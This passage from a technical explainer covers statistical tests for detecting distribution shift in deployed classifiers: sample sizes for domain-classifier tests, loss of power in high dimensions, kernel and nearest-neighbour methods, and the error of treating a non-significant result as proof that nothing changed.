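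The best domain classifier labels every scan with an implant "second hospital" and every other scan "first hospital". It correctly labels all of the first hospital's scans but only 10% of the second's, so its accuracy on balanced samples is 55%. If the share of new cases is $s$, the best accuracy is $1/2 + s/2$. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule that the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance, which is $s$ in this example.

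A 10% share therefore gives $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and requires about 620 held-out scans, 310 from each hospital. A 2% share gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and requires about 15,500 held-out scans. These figures exclude the scans used to train the domain classifier.

Six hundred scans seems like a lot for noticing something that anyone could see at a glance.

### Naming the shift in advance

Suppose that before the classifier goes into use, someone at the first hospital points out that its data contain no implants. The analyst can then decide to raise an alarm if any new scan shows one. This rule never gives a false alarm if the old population really has no implants. If 10% of new scans show implants, the chance that $m$ scans include at least one is $1 - 0.9^m$, which is 81% for $m = 16$, so the analyst needs 16 scans instead of 620. If the share is 2%, 80 scans are enough.

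The analyst can get some of this saving without knowing what to look for. The accuracy test assumes that a domain classifier that finds no difference guesses at random. If neither hospital had implants, this classifier would instead answer "first hospital" every time and score exactly 50% on a balanced sample. The test's threshold, about 53.3% for 620 scans, therefore allows for random variation that the classifier wouldn't show. The analyst could instead count how often it answers "second hospital" in each held-out sample. If it does so for none of 66 old scans and five of 66 new ones, the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. If 10% of the new scans show implants, there is an 80% chance of at least five such answers.

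| Scans needed for 80% power | 10% share | 2% share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a perfect domain classifier | 620 held out, half of them new | 15,500 held out, half of them new |
| Counts of its "second hospital" answers | 132 held out, half of them new | 670 held out, half of them new |
| Rule about implants, set in advance | 16 new | 80 new |

A lemma in *Minimax optimal testing by classification* (Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy, 2023) explains the pattern. The number of scans needed grows as $1/s$ when the domain classifier picks out a region that is very rare in the old population, and as $1/s^2$ when the region contains about half of that population. A classifier for testing may therefore do better by picking out a small region where the two distributions differ a lot. The paper concludes that it should not be trained simply to make the fewest mistakes, as classifiers usually are.

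The word "never" in the implant rule needs evidence. If 1,000 reference scans contain no implants, the true rate of implants could still be as high as 0.3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, the rule would raise a false alarm about 5% of the time with 16 scans, which is acceptable, but 21% of the time with 80.

The first step in the forum comment is to assume some set of possible distributions. The shorter and more definite the list of possible shifts, the less data a test needs, but a rule about implants has no power to detect a grainier scanner. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where the analyst knows only the form of the difference. The samples came from two normal distributions with the same mean and different spreads. With 50 points in each sample, a classical F-test, which assumes normal distributions and compares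 their variances, detected the difference 88% of the time, while the paper's general-purpose test detected it 15% of the time. With 500 points in each, the rates were 100% and 97%, so the advantage of knowing what to look for had nearly disappeared.

A hospital could reasonably use both approaches, with cheap rules for the changes its staff can foresee and a general test for the rest.

### What a general test achieves on images

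Kübler and colleagues' general-purpose test refines the classifier test. AutoML software automatically chooses and tunes a model on half of each sample, in this case within five minutes. The model learns to score inputs from one sample close to 1 and inputs from the other close to 0. The test statistic is the difference between the samples' average scores on the remaining halves, and shuffling the scores between the samples gives the p-value.

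Kübler and colleagues ran the test on a benchmark by Rabanser and colleagues, which uses small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10). The 33 simulated shifts for each dataset included random noise, rotation and zoom, the removal of one class, and *adversarial* changes (small alterations designed to make a classifier err). The shifts affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the new images. Kübler and colleagues repeated every setting five times at $\alpha = 0.05$. The table shows the percentage of shifts that each test detected, by the number of images in each sample before splitting.

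| Test | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML scores, all shifts | 17 | 24 | 37 | 46 | 50 | 62 | 67 | 87 |
| AutoML scores, 10% of images shifted | 9 | 15 | 14 | 24 | 27 | 45 | 52 | 68 |
| AutoML scores, 50% shifted | 15 | 17 | 45 | 52 | 58 | 66 | 72 | 94 |
| AutoML scores, 100% shifted | 26 | 40 | 53 | 62 | 66 | 75 | 78 | 100 |
| AutoML with yes-or-no answers, all shifts | 3 | 14 | 31 | 43 | 49 | 51 | 59 | 86 |
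| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on the original classifier's outputs, all shifts | 19 | 28 | 47 | 47 | 51 | 65 | 70 | 79 |

The accuracy test from the last section, which uses yes-or-no answers, did worse at every size. Reducing scores to yes or no loses information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 then count the same. Kübler and colleagues recommend using the scores.

These results are much worse than the implant calculation suggests. With 1,000 images in each sample and half of them held out, the power theorem gives a 94% chance of detecting a 10% share of perfectly distinguishable images with a perfect domain classifier. At that size, the yes-or-no version detected 32% of the benchmark's 10% shifts. Many of the shifted images looked much like the originals, and the classifier had to learn the difference from the images it was given. The 620 figure is therefore best treated as a minimum for the accuracy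 test.

Detection rates also vary widely around these averages, depending on the shift. When all the shifted images were of a single class and also rotated or moved, the test on raw pixels detected the shift every time with 100 images. When the images were only moderately rotated, moved or enlarged, it detected 30% of cases with 1,000 images and 57% with 10,000. More data did not always help. With 10,000 images, the AutoML test detected faint noise in 80% of cases when applied to raw pixels, but in 3%, no better than chance, when applied to the outputs of a classifier trained on the original images. Tests also tend to need more samples when the data has more dimensions.

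### The scans that train the test

If the analyst trains the domain classifier on half the scans and holds out the other half, the number of new scans needed doubles, from 310 to 620 for a 10% share and from 7,750 to 15,500 for a 2% share. Kübler and colleagues recommend an even split but say that it is generally not optimal. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find subtler differences, which raises $\varepsilon$, but needs more training data, which lowers $n$.

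Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, simulated shifts in a collection of 130,486 retinal images. In one simulation, the old sample included images of adequate, good and excellent quality, while the new one contained only adequate images. With 1,000 training images, a domain classifier detected this shift 47% of the time with 50 test images, 81% with 100 and 96% with 200.

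In another simulation, the new sample contained only women, who made up 60% of the old one. A domain classifier that identified a patient's sex perfectly would have an accuracy of 70%, and fewer than 40 held-out images would be enough for 80% power. But human experts can't see a patient's sex in a retinal image, and it is hard for a network to learn. With 1,000 training images, the test detected the shift in 4% of runs even with 500 test images, about the same as its false alarm rate. A larger test set would have been nearly useless, because the domain classifier had not learned to tell the two samples apart. The test needed 30,000 training images to detect the shift in 79% of runs.

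*Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing* (Ramdas, 2016) suggests that splitting the data need not weaken the test much. For two normal distributions with a known, common covariance that may differ in their means, a test based on the held-out accuracy of a simple linear classifier has power that improves at the best possible rate, though it may still be worse than the best test by a small constant factor. This result doesn't cover neural networks applied to retinal images, which are not normally distributed.

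To use all the data for testing, the analyst can train on one half and test on the other, then swap them and combine the results. Kübler and colleagues point out that the two results are then dependent, so the usual p-values no longer apply. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, derive a valid large-sample test of this type for a related problem, checking a classifier's predicted probabilities against labelled data. It requires that the domain classifier not change much when a single training example changes. Song and Chen (2021), in *A Fast and Effective Large-Scale Two-Sample Test Based on Kernels*, avoid the split with a kernel test that needs no training and accepts samples of different sizes.

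### When one sample is much smaller

New scans arrive every day, but the number of reference scans is often fixed. The uncertainty in a difference between two averages depends on $1/n_{ref} + 1/n_{new}$, where $n_{ref}$ and $n_{new}$ are the two sample sizes. This sum cannot fall below $1/n_{ref}$, however many new scans the hospital collects.

The requirements below are for a 10% share and a trained domain classifier that gives each answer about half the time, again with 80% power at the 5% level.

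| Held-out reference scans | Held-out new scans needed |
|---|---|
| 155 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 160 | About 4,500 |
| 200 | About 680 |
| 310 | 310 |
| 1,000 | About 180 |
| Unlimited | About 155 |

The first hospital should therefore set aside a large reference sample while it still can. Beyond about a thousand scans, though, enlarging that sample only slightly reduces the number of scans the second hospital needs for the test.

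*LOTTERY* (2026), which concerns tests with very few new observations, points out that splitting a small sample leaves too few inputs both to learn a difference and to test for it, and that a larger reference sample alone cannot fix this. If the second hospital has 40 scans, an even split leaves the domain classifier only 20 of them to learn from. Training on far more reference inputs than deployment inputs also makes the classifier less reliable. *From Imbalance to Evidence* (2026) proposes cutting the larger sample into slices about the size of the smaller one, training and testing a classifier on each slice, and combining the p-values.

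### When everything is significant

A busy hospital network may have the opposite problem. Suppose a domain classifier gets 50.5% of held-out scans right. The p-value is about 0.38 with 1,000 scans and about 0.0008 with 100,000. The hospitals differ by the same amount in both cases, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence of the difference.

By the sample-size formula, the accuracy test has 80% power to detect a new population that makes up 2.5% of deployment inputs with 10,000 held-out scans, or 0.25% with a million. If the cancer classifier got every scan in that 0.25% wrong, and nothing else had changed, its overall error rate would rise by at most a quarter of a percentage point. That could still matter a great deal to the one patient in 400 affected, but an alarm from a sample that large may reflect a shift that barely changes the overall error rate.

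Lowering $\alpha$ only postpones this. A better solution is to change the null hypothesis. Chen and Lei remark that in practice nobody expects an exact match, so they test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance the user chooses. They measure the difference as the AUC of the best possible domain classifier minus 0.5, which is always between a quarter and a half of the total variation distance.

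The accuracy test can have a tolerance too. Suppose the hospital is willing to ignore any total variation distance up to 2%, for which the best possible accuracy is 51%. The test then rejects only if the domain classifier's accuracy is significantly above 51%, rather than 50%. It needs about 960 held-out scans instead of 620 to detect a 10% share with 80% power, but it will no longer reject because of a 0.25% share, however many scans come in.

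A rejection is easy to interpret here. *Latent Two-Sample Testing* proves that no domain classifier can have an accuracy above one half plus half the total variation distance, so an accuracy clearly above 51% means that the distance is more than 2%. A failure to reject is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might have found a larger difference. The hospital also has to choose a sensible tolerance, which readers need to know in addition to "p < 0.05". *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls it essential to report such margins and thresholds explicitly.

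### A power analysis before deployment

The formulas require a value of $\varepsilon$, but nobody knows how well a domain classifier will do on future scans. The first hospital can instead simulate shifts in its own data and count how often the test detects them. Koch and colleagues estimated all their detection rates this way. The procedure might go as follows.

1. **Choose the smallest shift that matters.** Suppose the cancer classifier errs on 10% of ordinary scans and might err on half of the scans with implants. If the hospital can tolerate a rise of 2 percentage points in the overall error rate, the test should be able to detect a 5% share of implants, because 5% of the 40-point difference is 2 points.
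2. **Simulate it, along with other plausible shifts.** The analyst divides the held-out scans into two separate pools, leaves one alone and alters the other. Koch and colleagues selected particular groups of patients, and in one experiment made low-quality images 5, 10 or 100 times as likely to appear. For numerical data, *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) has a convenient set of alterations: moving one variable up by a fixed amount, stretching it around its mean, and changing the correlations between variables.
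3. **Run the whole test many times.** Each run draws fresh samples of the planned size from the two pools and includes training the domain classifier. The share of runs that reject is an estimate of the power. With 200 runs and a true power of 80%, its standard error is about 3 percentage points. With five runs it is 18.
4. **Run it with no shift.** Both samples now come from the unaltered data, and the test should reject in at most about 5% of runs. If it rejects much more often, there is a mistake somewhere, such as scans of one patient in both the training and the held-out parts.
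5. **Vary the sample size, the strength of the shift and the split.** *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) did this for sample size with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, applied to a measure of language models' uncertainty about each *token* (a word or piece of a word). It drew samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens from each of two classes, for 80 combinations of model and dataset. Power rose with sample size in most of them, but in some it was still short of 100% at 10,000 tokens.
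6. **Write down the result before the first real test.** If the second hospital can supply only 200 scans a month, the analyst should record the smallest shift that 200 scans can detect. The hospital can then decide whether to wait for more scans, accept a higher $\alpha$, or use a rule aimed at a particular change.

The analysis depends on how realistic the simulations are. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that theirs don't cover the variety of shifts that occur in practice, and they recommend trying the tests on records of shifts that a deployed system has encountered. If the pool of held-out scans is small, repeated draws will contain many of the same scans, and the estimated power may be far from the true value even after thousands of runs. The calculation also covers only the unlabelled scans that the test needs, so the hospital has to calculate separately how many labels to ask for after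 an alarm.

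## Why do tests weaken on high-dimensional data, and what helps?

A scan has thousands of pixels, and a shift may leave most of them almost unchanged. Those pixels still differ slightly between any two samples by chance. A test that adds up differences over all the pixels therefore includes a lot of noise, which can hide a small real difference. For a test that compares averages, we can calculate how much noise each extra feature adds.

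### The distance between two averages

Suppose each scan consists of $d$ independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1 at both hospitals. The hospitals' means differ by a vector $\delta$ of length $\|\delta\|$. The analyst averages $n$ scans from each hospital and computes the squared distance $T$ between the two averages.

Take one feature that has not changed. Its average has variance $1/n$ at each hospital, so the difference between the averages has variance $2/n$. The square of that difference has a mean of $2/n$ and a variance of $8/n^2$. Adding up $d$ features and including the real shift gives

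$$E[T] = \frac{2d}{n} + \|\delta\|^2, \qquad SD(T) = \sqrt{\frac{8d}{n^2} + \frac{8\|\delta\|^2}{n}}$$

The term $2d/n$ in the mean does no harm, because the analyst knows it and can subtract it. The spread is the problem. Without a shift, the standard deviation of $T$ is $\sqrt{8d}/n$. For large $d$, $T$ is roughly normal, so a test at the 5% level rejects if $T$ exceeds $2d/n$ by more than 1.645 standard deviations. For 80% power, $\|\delta\|^2$ has to equal about 1.645 + 0.84 standard deviations, which gives

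$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 0.84)\sqrt{8d}}{\|\delta\|^2} \approx \frac{7.03\sqrt{d}}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

If the means are 0.5 apart, the test needs about 280 scans from each hospital for 100 features and about 2,800 for 10,000 features. (Including the second term under the root raises these figures to about 313 and 2,850.) With 10,000 features and 280 scans from each hospital, the power is about 8%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

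The distance between the means was the same in both cases. If every feature instead moves by a fixed amount, that distance grows with the number of features, because each new feature adds to the shift as well as to the noise. With a move of 0.05 per feature, the means are 0.5 apart with 100 features and 5 apart with 10,000.

| Scans needed from each hospital | 100 features | 10,000 features |
|---|---|---|
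| Means 0.5 apart in total | 280 | 2,800 |
| Every feature moves by 0.05 | 280 | 28 |
| Means 0.5 apart, direction known in advance | 50 | 50 |

In the last row, the analyst knows which direction the means will move and measures only that direction, so noise in the other directions doesn't affect the test. The rule about implants had the same kind of advantage.

Counting pixels overstates the difficulty for real scans, since neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose 10,000 pixels form 100 groups of 100 identical pixels. The squared distance, including noise, is then 100 times the squared distance between the 100 group values, so the test needs no more scans than for 100 features.

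### Why kernel tests seemed to be immune

Whether a test keeps its power in high-dimensional simulations depends on the shift the experimenter chooses. In *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argued that this choice partly explains why many people wrongly thought that the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and similar tests kept their power as the dimension grew. Gretton and colleagues had moved the mean in every coordinate in one experiment, and power fell only very slowly, but it fell fast in another experiment, where Gretton and a different group of co-authors moved the mean in a single coordinate. Neither paper justified its choice of shift.

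Reddi and colleagues propose keeping the Kullback-Leibler divergence constant as the dimension grows to make comparisons fair, because this divergence limits any test's performance. For the normal distributions above, it equals $\|\delta\|^2/2$, so a fair shift keeps the means a fixed distance apart. They simulated fair shifts in the mean of normal and Laplace distributions, and in the variance of one feature. In every case, the MMD test lost power as the dimension grew, at every kernel scale they tried.

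The true MMD gets smaller as the dimension grows. For normal distributions with means a fixed distance apart, the squared MMD falls as $1/d$ even with the best kernel scale, so it is about 100 times smaller with 10,000 features than with 100. Chance variation in the estimate falls only as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the required sample again grows with $\sqrt{d}$. The belief that high dimension does not affect the test also had a more respectable source, an upper bound on the estimate's error that does not depend on the dimension, but that bound does not account for the shrinking MMD.

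A badly chosen scale makes this much worse. If the scale is too small, the squared MMD falls exponentially with dimension. The median distance between points works well for the normal distributions but poorly for the Laplace distributions, where Reddi and colleagues found that a larger scale works better. They describe their paper as a first step that does not settle the question.

*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) proved that in high dimensions a Gaussian-kernel MMD test has the same power against a shift in the mean as a test designed only for such shifts. This is because a large kernel scale makes the exponent small, and $e^{-u}$ is close to $1 - u$ for small $u$, so the kernel is nearly a linear function of the squared distance between two scans. The average similarities in the MMD then combine into the squared distance between the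 two means, so the calculation above applies to the MMD test too.

They also proved a lower bound. For normal distributions with independent, equally variable features, no test can guarantee more power if the shift has a known length but may point in any direction. This changes how one should read the earlier finding. Kernel tests do lose power, but for this problem nothing else would do better without knowing more about the shift. (The theorem about the MMD needs a scale that grows faster than the median distance. For the median itself, Ramdas and colleagues rely on simulations.)

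Hotelling's test, an older extension of the t-test to many features, does worse than this because it has to estimate how the features vary together. For 10,000 features, that means about 50 million variances and covariances. Ramdas and colleagues cite a 1996 proof that its power falls to the false-alarm rate when the number of features is close to the number of observations. Faster approximations to the MMD also lose power. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2014) analyses a version that compares only some of the pairs. For means a fixed distance apart, its power approaches 100% if the number of scans grows faster than $d$. The full version only needs growth faster than $\sqrt{d}$, so a hospital with few scans should compare all the pairs.

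### If the shift could be anything

Growth with $\sqrt{d}$ is mild, and it relies on the assumption that the hospitals can differ only in their averages. The requirement can be far higher without any assumption about the form of the difference.

Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant settled this in 2014 for discrete distributions. Suppose that each case takes one of $N$ possible values, and that the two distributions are either equal or at least $\varepsilon$ apart. Here $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. To give the right answer at least two times in three for every such pair of distributions, a test needs a number of samples of the order of

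$$\max\left(\frac{N^{2/3}}{\varepsilon^{4/3}},\ \frac{N^{1/2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}\right)$$

There is a test that achieves this, so the bound is tight up to a constant factor.

With 20 yes-or-no features, a scan can have any of $2^{20}$ patterns, or about a million. For a total variation distance of 10%, the expression comes to about 88,000 scans. With 100 such features, it comes to about $10^{21}$, and no hospital will ever collect that many scans, even if the constant factor is small.

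The number is so large because, in the worst case, the analyst has no idea which patterns tend to change together. The samples are then informative only when a pattern repeats, either twice at one hospital or once at each. With $2^{100}$ patterns, that may never happen.

Ordinary shifts are usually much easier to detect. Suppose one of the features becomes more common, rising from 50% of scans to 60%. That alone makes the total variation distance at least 10%. Testing each feature separately with the Bonferroni correction detects the change 80% of the time with about 730 scans from each hospital if there are 20 features, and about 900 if there are 100. The hard shifts scatter small changes over a huge number of combinations and leave the frequency of each feature unchanged. A test with a sample of practical size can't detect most of those shifts. This is another reason the forum comment's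 first step, assuming a set of possible distributions, matters so much.

### Testing fewer numbers

Reducing the data to fewer dimensions lets a test detect some shifts with fewer scans but makes others harder to detect, depending on how much of the shift the reduction preserves. In the earlier example, each scan has 10,000 features and the means are 0.5 apart. If the analyst reduces each scan to 100 numbers that preserve the entire shift, and the noise in them is still independent with variance 1, the test needs 280 scans instead of 2,800. If the analyst instead projects the scans onto 100 random directions, the projection keeps on average only a hundredth of the squared distance between the means, so the test needs about 28,000 scans, ten times as many as with no reduction.

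*Failing Loudly*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, is still a common baseline for choosing a representation. Rabanser and colleagues used the digits and small photographs described earlier, with 784 and 3,072 numbers per image. They trained their networks on 50,000 digits and 40,000 photographs. For each dataset they kept 10,000 further images as a reference and applied the simulated shifts to another 10,000. They compared these representations:

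- the raw pixels;
- 32 principal components;
- 32 random weighted sums of pixels;
- 32 numbers from an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress an image and reconstruct it;
- 32 numbers from an autoencoder with random weights, which nobody had trained;
- the ten class probabilities from a classifier trained for the original task;
- that classifier's single predicted class;
- the answer of a domain classifier.

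They ran MMD tests and Bonferroni-corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on every representation with several numbers. They used a chi-squared test for the predicted class and a binomial test for the domain classifier. Samples ranged from 10 to 10,000 images, but the MMD tests stopped at 1,000 because they require so much computation. The table gives the percentage of simulated shifts that each combination detected at the 5% level.

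| Representation | One test per feature, 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 | MMD, 100 images | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36 | 54 | 72 | 28 | 55 |
| Principal components | 36 | 54 | 63 | 38 | 55 |
| Random weighted sums | 27 | 55 | 68 | 31 | 54 |
| Trained autoencoder | 38 | 55 | 69 | 38 | 59 |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33 | 56 | 77 | 43 | 61 |
| Class probabilities | 47 | 70 | 79 | 35 | 50 |
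| Predicted class (chi-squared) | 22 | 46 | 57 | – | – |
| Domain classifier (binomial) | 21 | 51 | 67 | – | – |

Separate tests on the class probabilities did best at nearly every sample size. The authors were somewhat surprised, because they had expected the heavy Bonferroni correction to put separate tests at a disadvantage. The method is also convenient, since any classifier that needs monitoring already provides its class probabilities.

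Reducing the number of features helped little by itself. With 1,000 images and one test per feature, principal components, random sums and both autoencoders detected 54% to 56% of shifts, and raw pixels detected 54%. Class probabilities have some advantage because there are fewer of them. With 784 pixels and 100 images in each sample, the corrected Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a shift only if some pixel's two distributions differ by about 0.32 or more. With ten probabilities, a difference of about 0.24 is enough. But representations with 32 numbers have most of this advantage too, so it can't be the whole explanation. The classifier had learned to respond to the shapes that identify a digit or an object, and many of the simulated shifts changed those shapes.

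The kind of shift made more difference than the representation. The next table gives the detection rates for separate tests on class probabilities.

| Simulated shift | 100 images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate noise | 13 | 23 | 37 |
| Strong noise | 63 | 87 | 100 |
| Slight rotation, movement and zoom | 30 | 70 | 93 |
| Moderate rotation, movement and zoom | 67 | 90 | 100 |
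| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 70 | 97 | 100 |
| Adversarial changes | 43 | 83 | 90 |
| Some or all images of one class removed | 7 | 40 | 70 |
| Moderate image changes and a class removed | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Only one class left, some images also altered | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each figure combines 30 runs, from two datasets, three proportions of affected images and five random splits. A difference of 10 percentage points between two rows could easily be chance, but the difference between faint and strong noise is too large to be chance.

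The tests also detected a shift that nobody had simulated, between the digit dataset's original training and test images. The dataset's creators had supposedly split the images at random, but Rabanser and colleagues noticed that the sixes in the training images lean slightly further to the right than those in the test images. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the two sets of sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$.

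### Why the model's own outputs work

The winning method uses *black-box shift detection*, which Lipton, Wang and Smola introduced in 2018 for label shift. It needs only the classifier's outputs.

With enough data, this approach is guaranteed to detect any label shift if the classifier's *confusion matrix*, the table of how often it gives each prediction for each true class, is invertible. As long as the appearance of each class stays the same, this table converts any mix of true classes into a mix of predictions. If the matrix is invertible, different mixes of classes always produce different mixes of predictions. This extends the earlier example of flagged masses to any number of classes.

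The condition fails, for example, if the classifier recognises scans without a mass but gives the same distribution of predictions for benign and malignant masses. A change in the ratio of benign to malignant masses then doesn't change the overall distribution of predictions.

Most of the shifts in *Failing Loudly* changed the images themselves, which the guarantee does not cover. For those shifts, the method worked in experiments on two collections of small images. Its success may depend on how the classifier reacts to a particular distortion, because a classifier that has learned to ignore noise will produce much the same outputs with or without it.

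### Looking inside the network

The layers before the output contain information that the output leaves out. *MAGDiff* (Arnal, Hensel and colleagues, 2024) builds a representation from one of these layers.

1. Choose a layer of the trained classifier. For each connection into that layer, multiply the connection's weight by the activity of the unit it comes from. The table of all these products is the image's *activation graph*.
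2. Average the activation graphs of up to 1,000 training images from each class.
3. For every reference image and every new image, compute the distance between its own graph and each class average. Ten classes give ten numbers.
4. Run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the ten numbers, with a Bonferroni correction.

The last step is the same as for class probabilities, so comparing the two methods mostly means comparing their representations. Arnal and colleagues did this on several standard image datasets, applying noise, blur and geometric changes at six strengths each to 25%, 50% or 100% of the images. They drew new samples 1,500 times for every setting. The table shows the average percentage of runs in which each method detected the shift.

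| Images in each sample | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation graphs | 7.4 | 17.1 | 27.6 | 40.7 | 54.7 | 71.4 | 80.4 |
| Class probabilities | 4.0 | 9.8 | 15.6 | 24.7 | 35.3 | 49.7 | 59.2 |

With activation graphs, the test needed less than half as many images to reach the same power as with class probabilities. In some settings the difference was much larger. With 100 digits in each sample and the strongest blur applied to half the new digits, the test detected the shift 92% of the time using activation graphs and 5% of the time using class probabilities.

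The averages mean little on their own, because they depend on which shifts Arnal and colleagues included. They chose strengths ranging from nearly undetectable for both methods to easy for both. They also compared against only one other method, the test on class probabilities, which they chose because it had performed best in *Failing Loudly*. With the weaker blurs, that test rejected in almost none of the 1,500 runs, although it was allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 5%. Some of its weakness may therefore come from an overly strict correction. Arnal and colleagues mention that other ways of combining the tests might have more power.

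The choice of layer also affects power. On a dataset of clothing images, tests using the last layer had an average power of 44.9%, slightly below the 46.2% for class probabilities, while the third layer from the end reached 53.7%. Activation graphs did not improve detection of label shift. The authors had expected this because a classifier's outputs already summarise what it has learned about the labels.

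### Kernels that adapt to the data

The Gaussian kernel gives every feature the same importance, but a learned kernel can ignore irrelevant ones. The analyst trains the kernel on part of the data, choosing settings that make the expected test statistic large compared with its random variation, and then runs the test on the rest. In a *deep kernel*, the settings include the weights of a neural network, which turns each scan into features before the kernel compares them. The test can then use features suited to the data, but splitting the sample leaves less data for the test itself.

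Song and Chen compared their kernel test, which needs no training, with several tests that tune a kernel. Two of these compare the samples at five locations and learn both the locations and the kernel's scale from training data. The simulated samples had 10,000 points each and came from normal distributions that differed in the mean or the variance of a single feature. One of the two learned tests lost power quickly as the number of features grew, and the other did so for changes in variance. Song and Chen's test kept more power overall, especially for changes in variance. With 100 features, it took about 0.3 seconds, compared with 20 and 55 seconds for the learned tests.

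Song and Chen's test does well on variance because it also tests the difference between the average similarity within the first sample and the average within the second. The MMD adds these two averages. If the second hospital's scans are more varied, they are less similar to each other, and adding the averages can obscure part of this change, while taking their difference does not.

Learning a kernel may still be worthwhile for scans despite these results. The simulated data had no edges, textures or shapes for a neural network to learn, and the learned tests in this comparison tuned only five locations and a scale.

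### A nearest-neighbour test for text

*ASK-NN*, a preprint from July 2026, is a recent attempt to find a better statistic for high-dimensional representations of text. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) pool the two samples and find the nearest neighbour of each reference point. They then count how many of these neighbours are also reference points. With 250 points in each sample, the expected count is about 125 if the distributions are equal. A much higher count suggests that they differ. (The test can also use several neighbours per point.)

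An older test by Henze, from 1988, makes the same count for both samples and adds the two. It fails badly when the new points are more spread out. Suppose the number of features $d$ is large and their standard deviation is twice as large in the new sample. The squared distance is then about $2d$ between two reference points, $5d$ between a reference point and a new point, and $8d$ between two new points, so the nearest neighbour of nearly every point is a reference point. Henze's test counts about 250 matches from the reference sample and none from the new one. Without any shift, the expected total is 249.5, so the test misses the shift. ASK-NN detects it because it counts only the reference sample's matches, about 250 against an expected 125.

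Zakharov and colleagues compared several tests in simulations, using normal distributions with 2 to 2,500 features and 250 points in each sample. For changes in variance, ASK-NN had the highest power and the MMD test came second, while Henze's test lost nearly all its power. For changes in the mean, ASK-NN had less power than two older methods, the MMD test and Hotelling's test. This is to be expected, since a shift in the mean changes all the distances between the samples a little, and a test that uses only nearest neighbours leaves out most of them.

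All the simulated changes in variance made the new sample more spread out, but the same arithmetic suggests that the test would miss a change that made it less spread out. If the new sample has half the standard deviation, the squared distances are about $2d$ between reference points and $1.25d$ between a reference point and a new one. Nearly every reference point's nearest neighbour is then a new point, so the count is close to zero, and the test rejects only for high counts. A hospital with a better scanner and more uniform images could produce data like this.

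The first experiment on text compared scientific abstracts written by people with abstracts written by GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A separate model turned each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Most of the tests could tell the two sources apart when the samples were moderately large. The false-alarm rate of ASK-NN could stray from 5% when its p-value came from a formula, but computing the p-value by shuffling the source labels fixed this.

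The second experiment tested whether differences between a prompt and a language model's response indicate that the response contains invented claims. It made six comparisons, using three datasets and two language models. ASK-NN ranked first alone in two, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.78, and tied with Henze's test for first in two more. With Mistral-7B on conversational questions, it scored 0.69, below the MMD test's 0.73 and slightly below Henze's test. With LLaMA-2-7B on summaries of news articles, it scored 0.54 and Henze's test scored 0.55. The reported uncertainties are between 0.02 and 0.07, so most of these differences are too small to rank the methods.

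Neither experiment involves change over time, although the full title refers to detecting "distribution drifts in natural language". One experiment compares human and machine writing, and the other compares prompts with responses. It is still unknown how well the test would detect a gradual change in the questions people send to a deployed model.

### What a representation discards

Like any method that compares representations of the data, all these methods cannot detect a shift that leaves the distribution of the compared numbers unchanged. This is a more serious problem than low power because more data won't fix it.

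Class probabilities contain no information about features the classifier doesn't use. That may be why, in Kübler and colleagues' experiment with faint noise, a test on a classifier's outputs missed what a test on raw pixels usually detected. Something similar could happen with the breast implants, which a radiologist would notice at once. If the classifier produces the same distribution of probabilities for scans with implants as for other scans, a test on those probabilities won't detect that a tenth of the patients have implants.

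As a precaution, an analyst can test more than one representation. A hospital might use class probabilities to look for a change in its mix of patients, and an inner layer to look for changes in the images. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the analyst can run the two tests at 2.5% each. In the example with 100 features and means 0.5 apart, this raises the requirement only from 280 scans to about 320. Adding a representation doesn't always help, though. Arnal and colleagues got unimpressive results when they put class probabilities and activation graphs into one set of tests, and they blamed the stricter Bonferroni correction.

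## If the test finds no difference, can the model still be trusted?

The fifth step of the comment under *Structural Risk Minimization* goes from a non-significant test to the conclusion that the distributions are close, so the old error guarantee mostly still applies. This inference is invalid as it stands, a mistake statisticians call accepting the null hypothesis. A p-value above 0.05 means the data are compatible with no difference, but they are often also compatible with a large one.

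If a domain classifier correctly identifies the hospital for 106 of 200 held-out scans, the p-value is about 0.22, so the test does not reject. But a 95% confidence interval for the classifier's true accuracy runs from about 46% to 60%, and 60% accuracy would mean a total variation distance of at least 20% between the hospitals. We would expect a result like this from identical hospitals, but the same result would not be very surprising if a tenth of the new scans were of a kind that never appeared at the first hospital.

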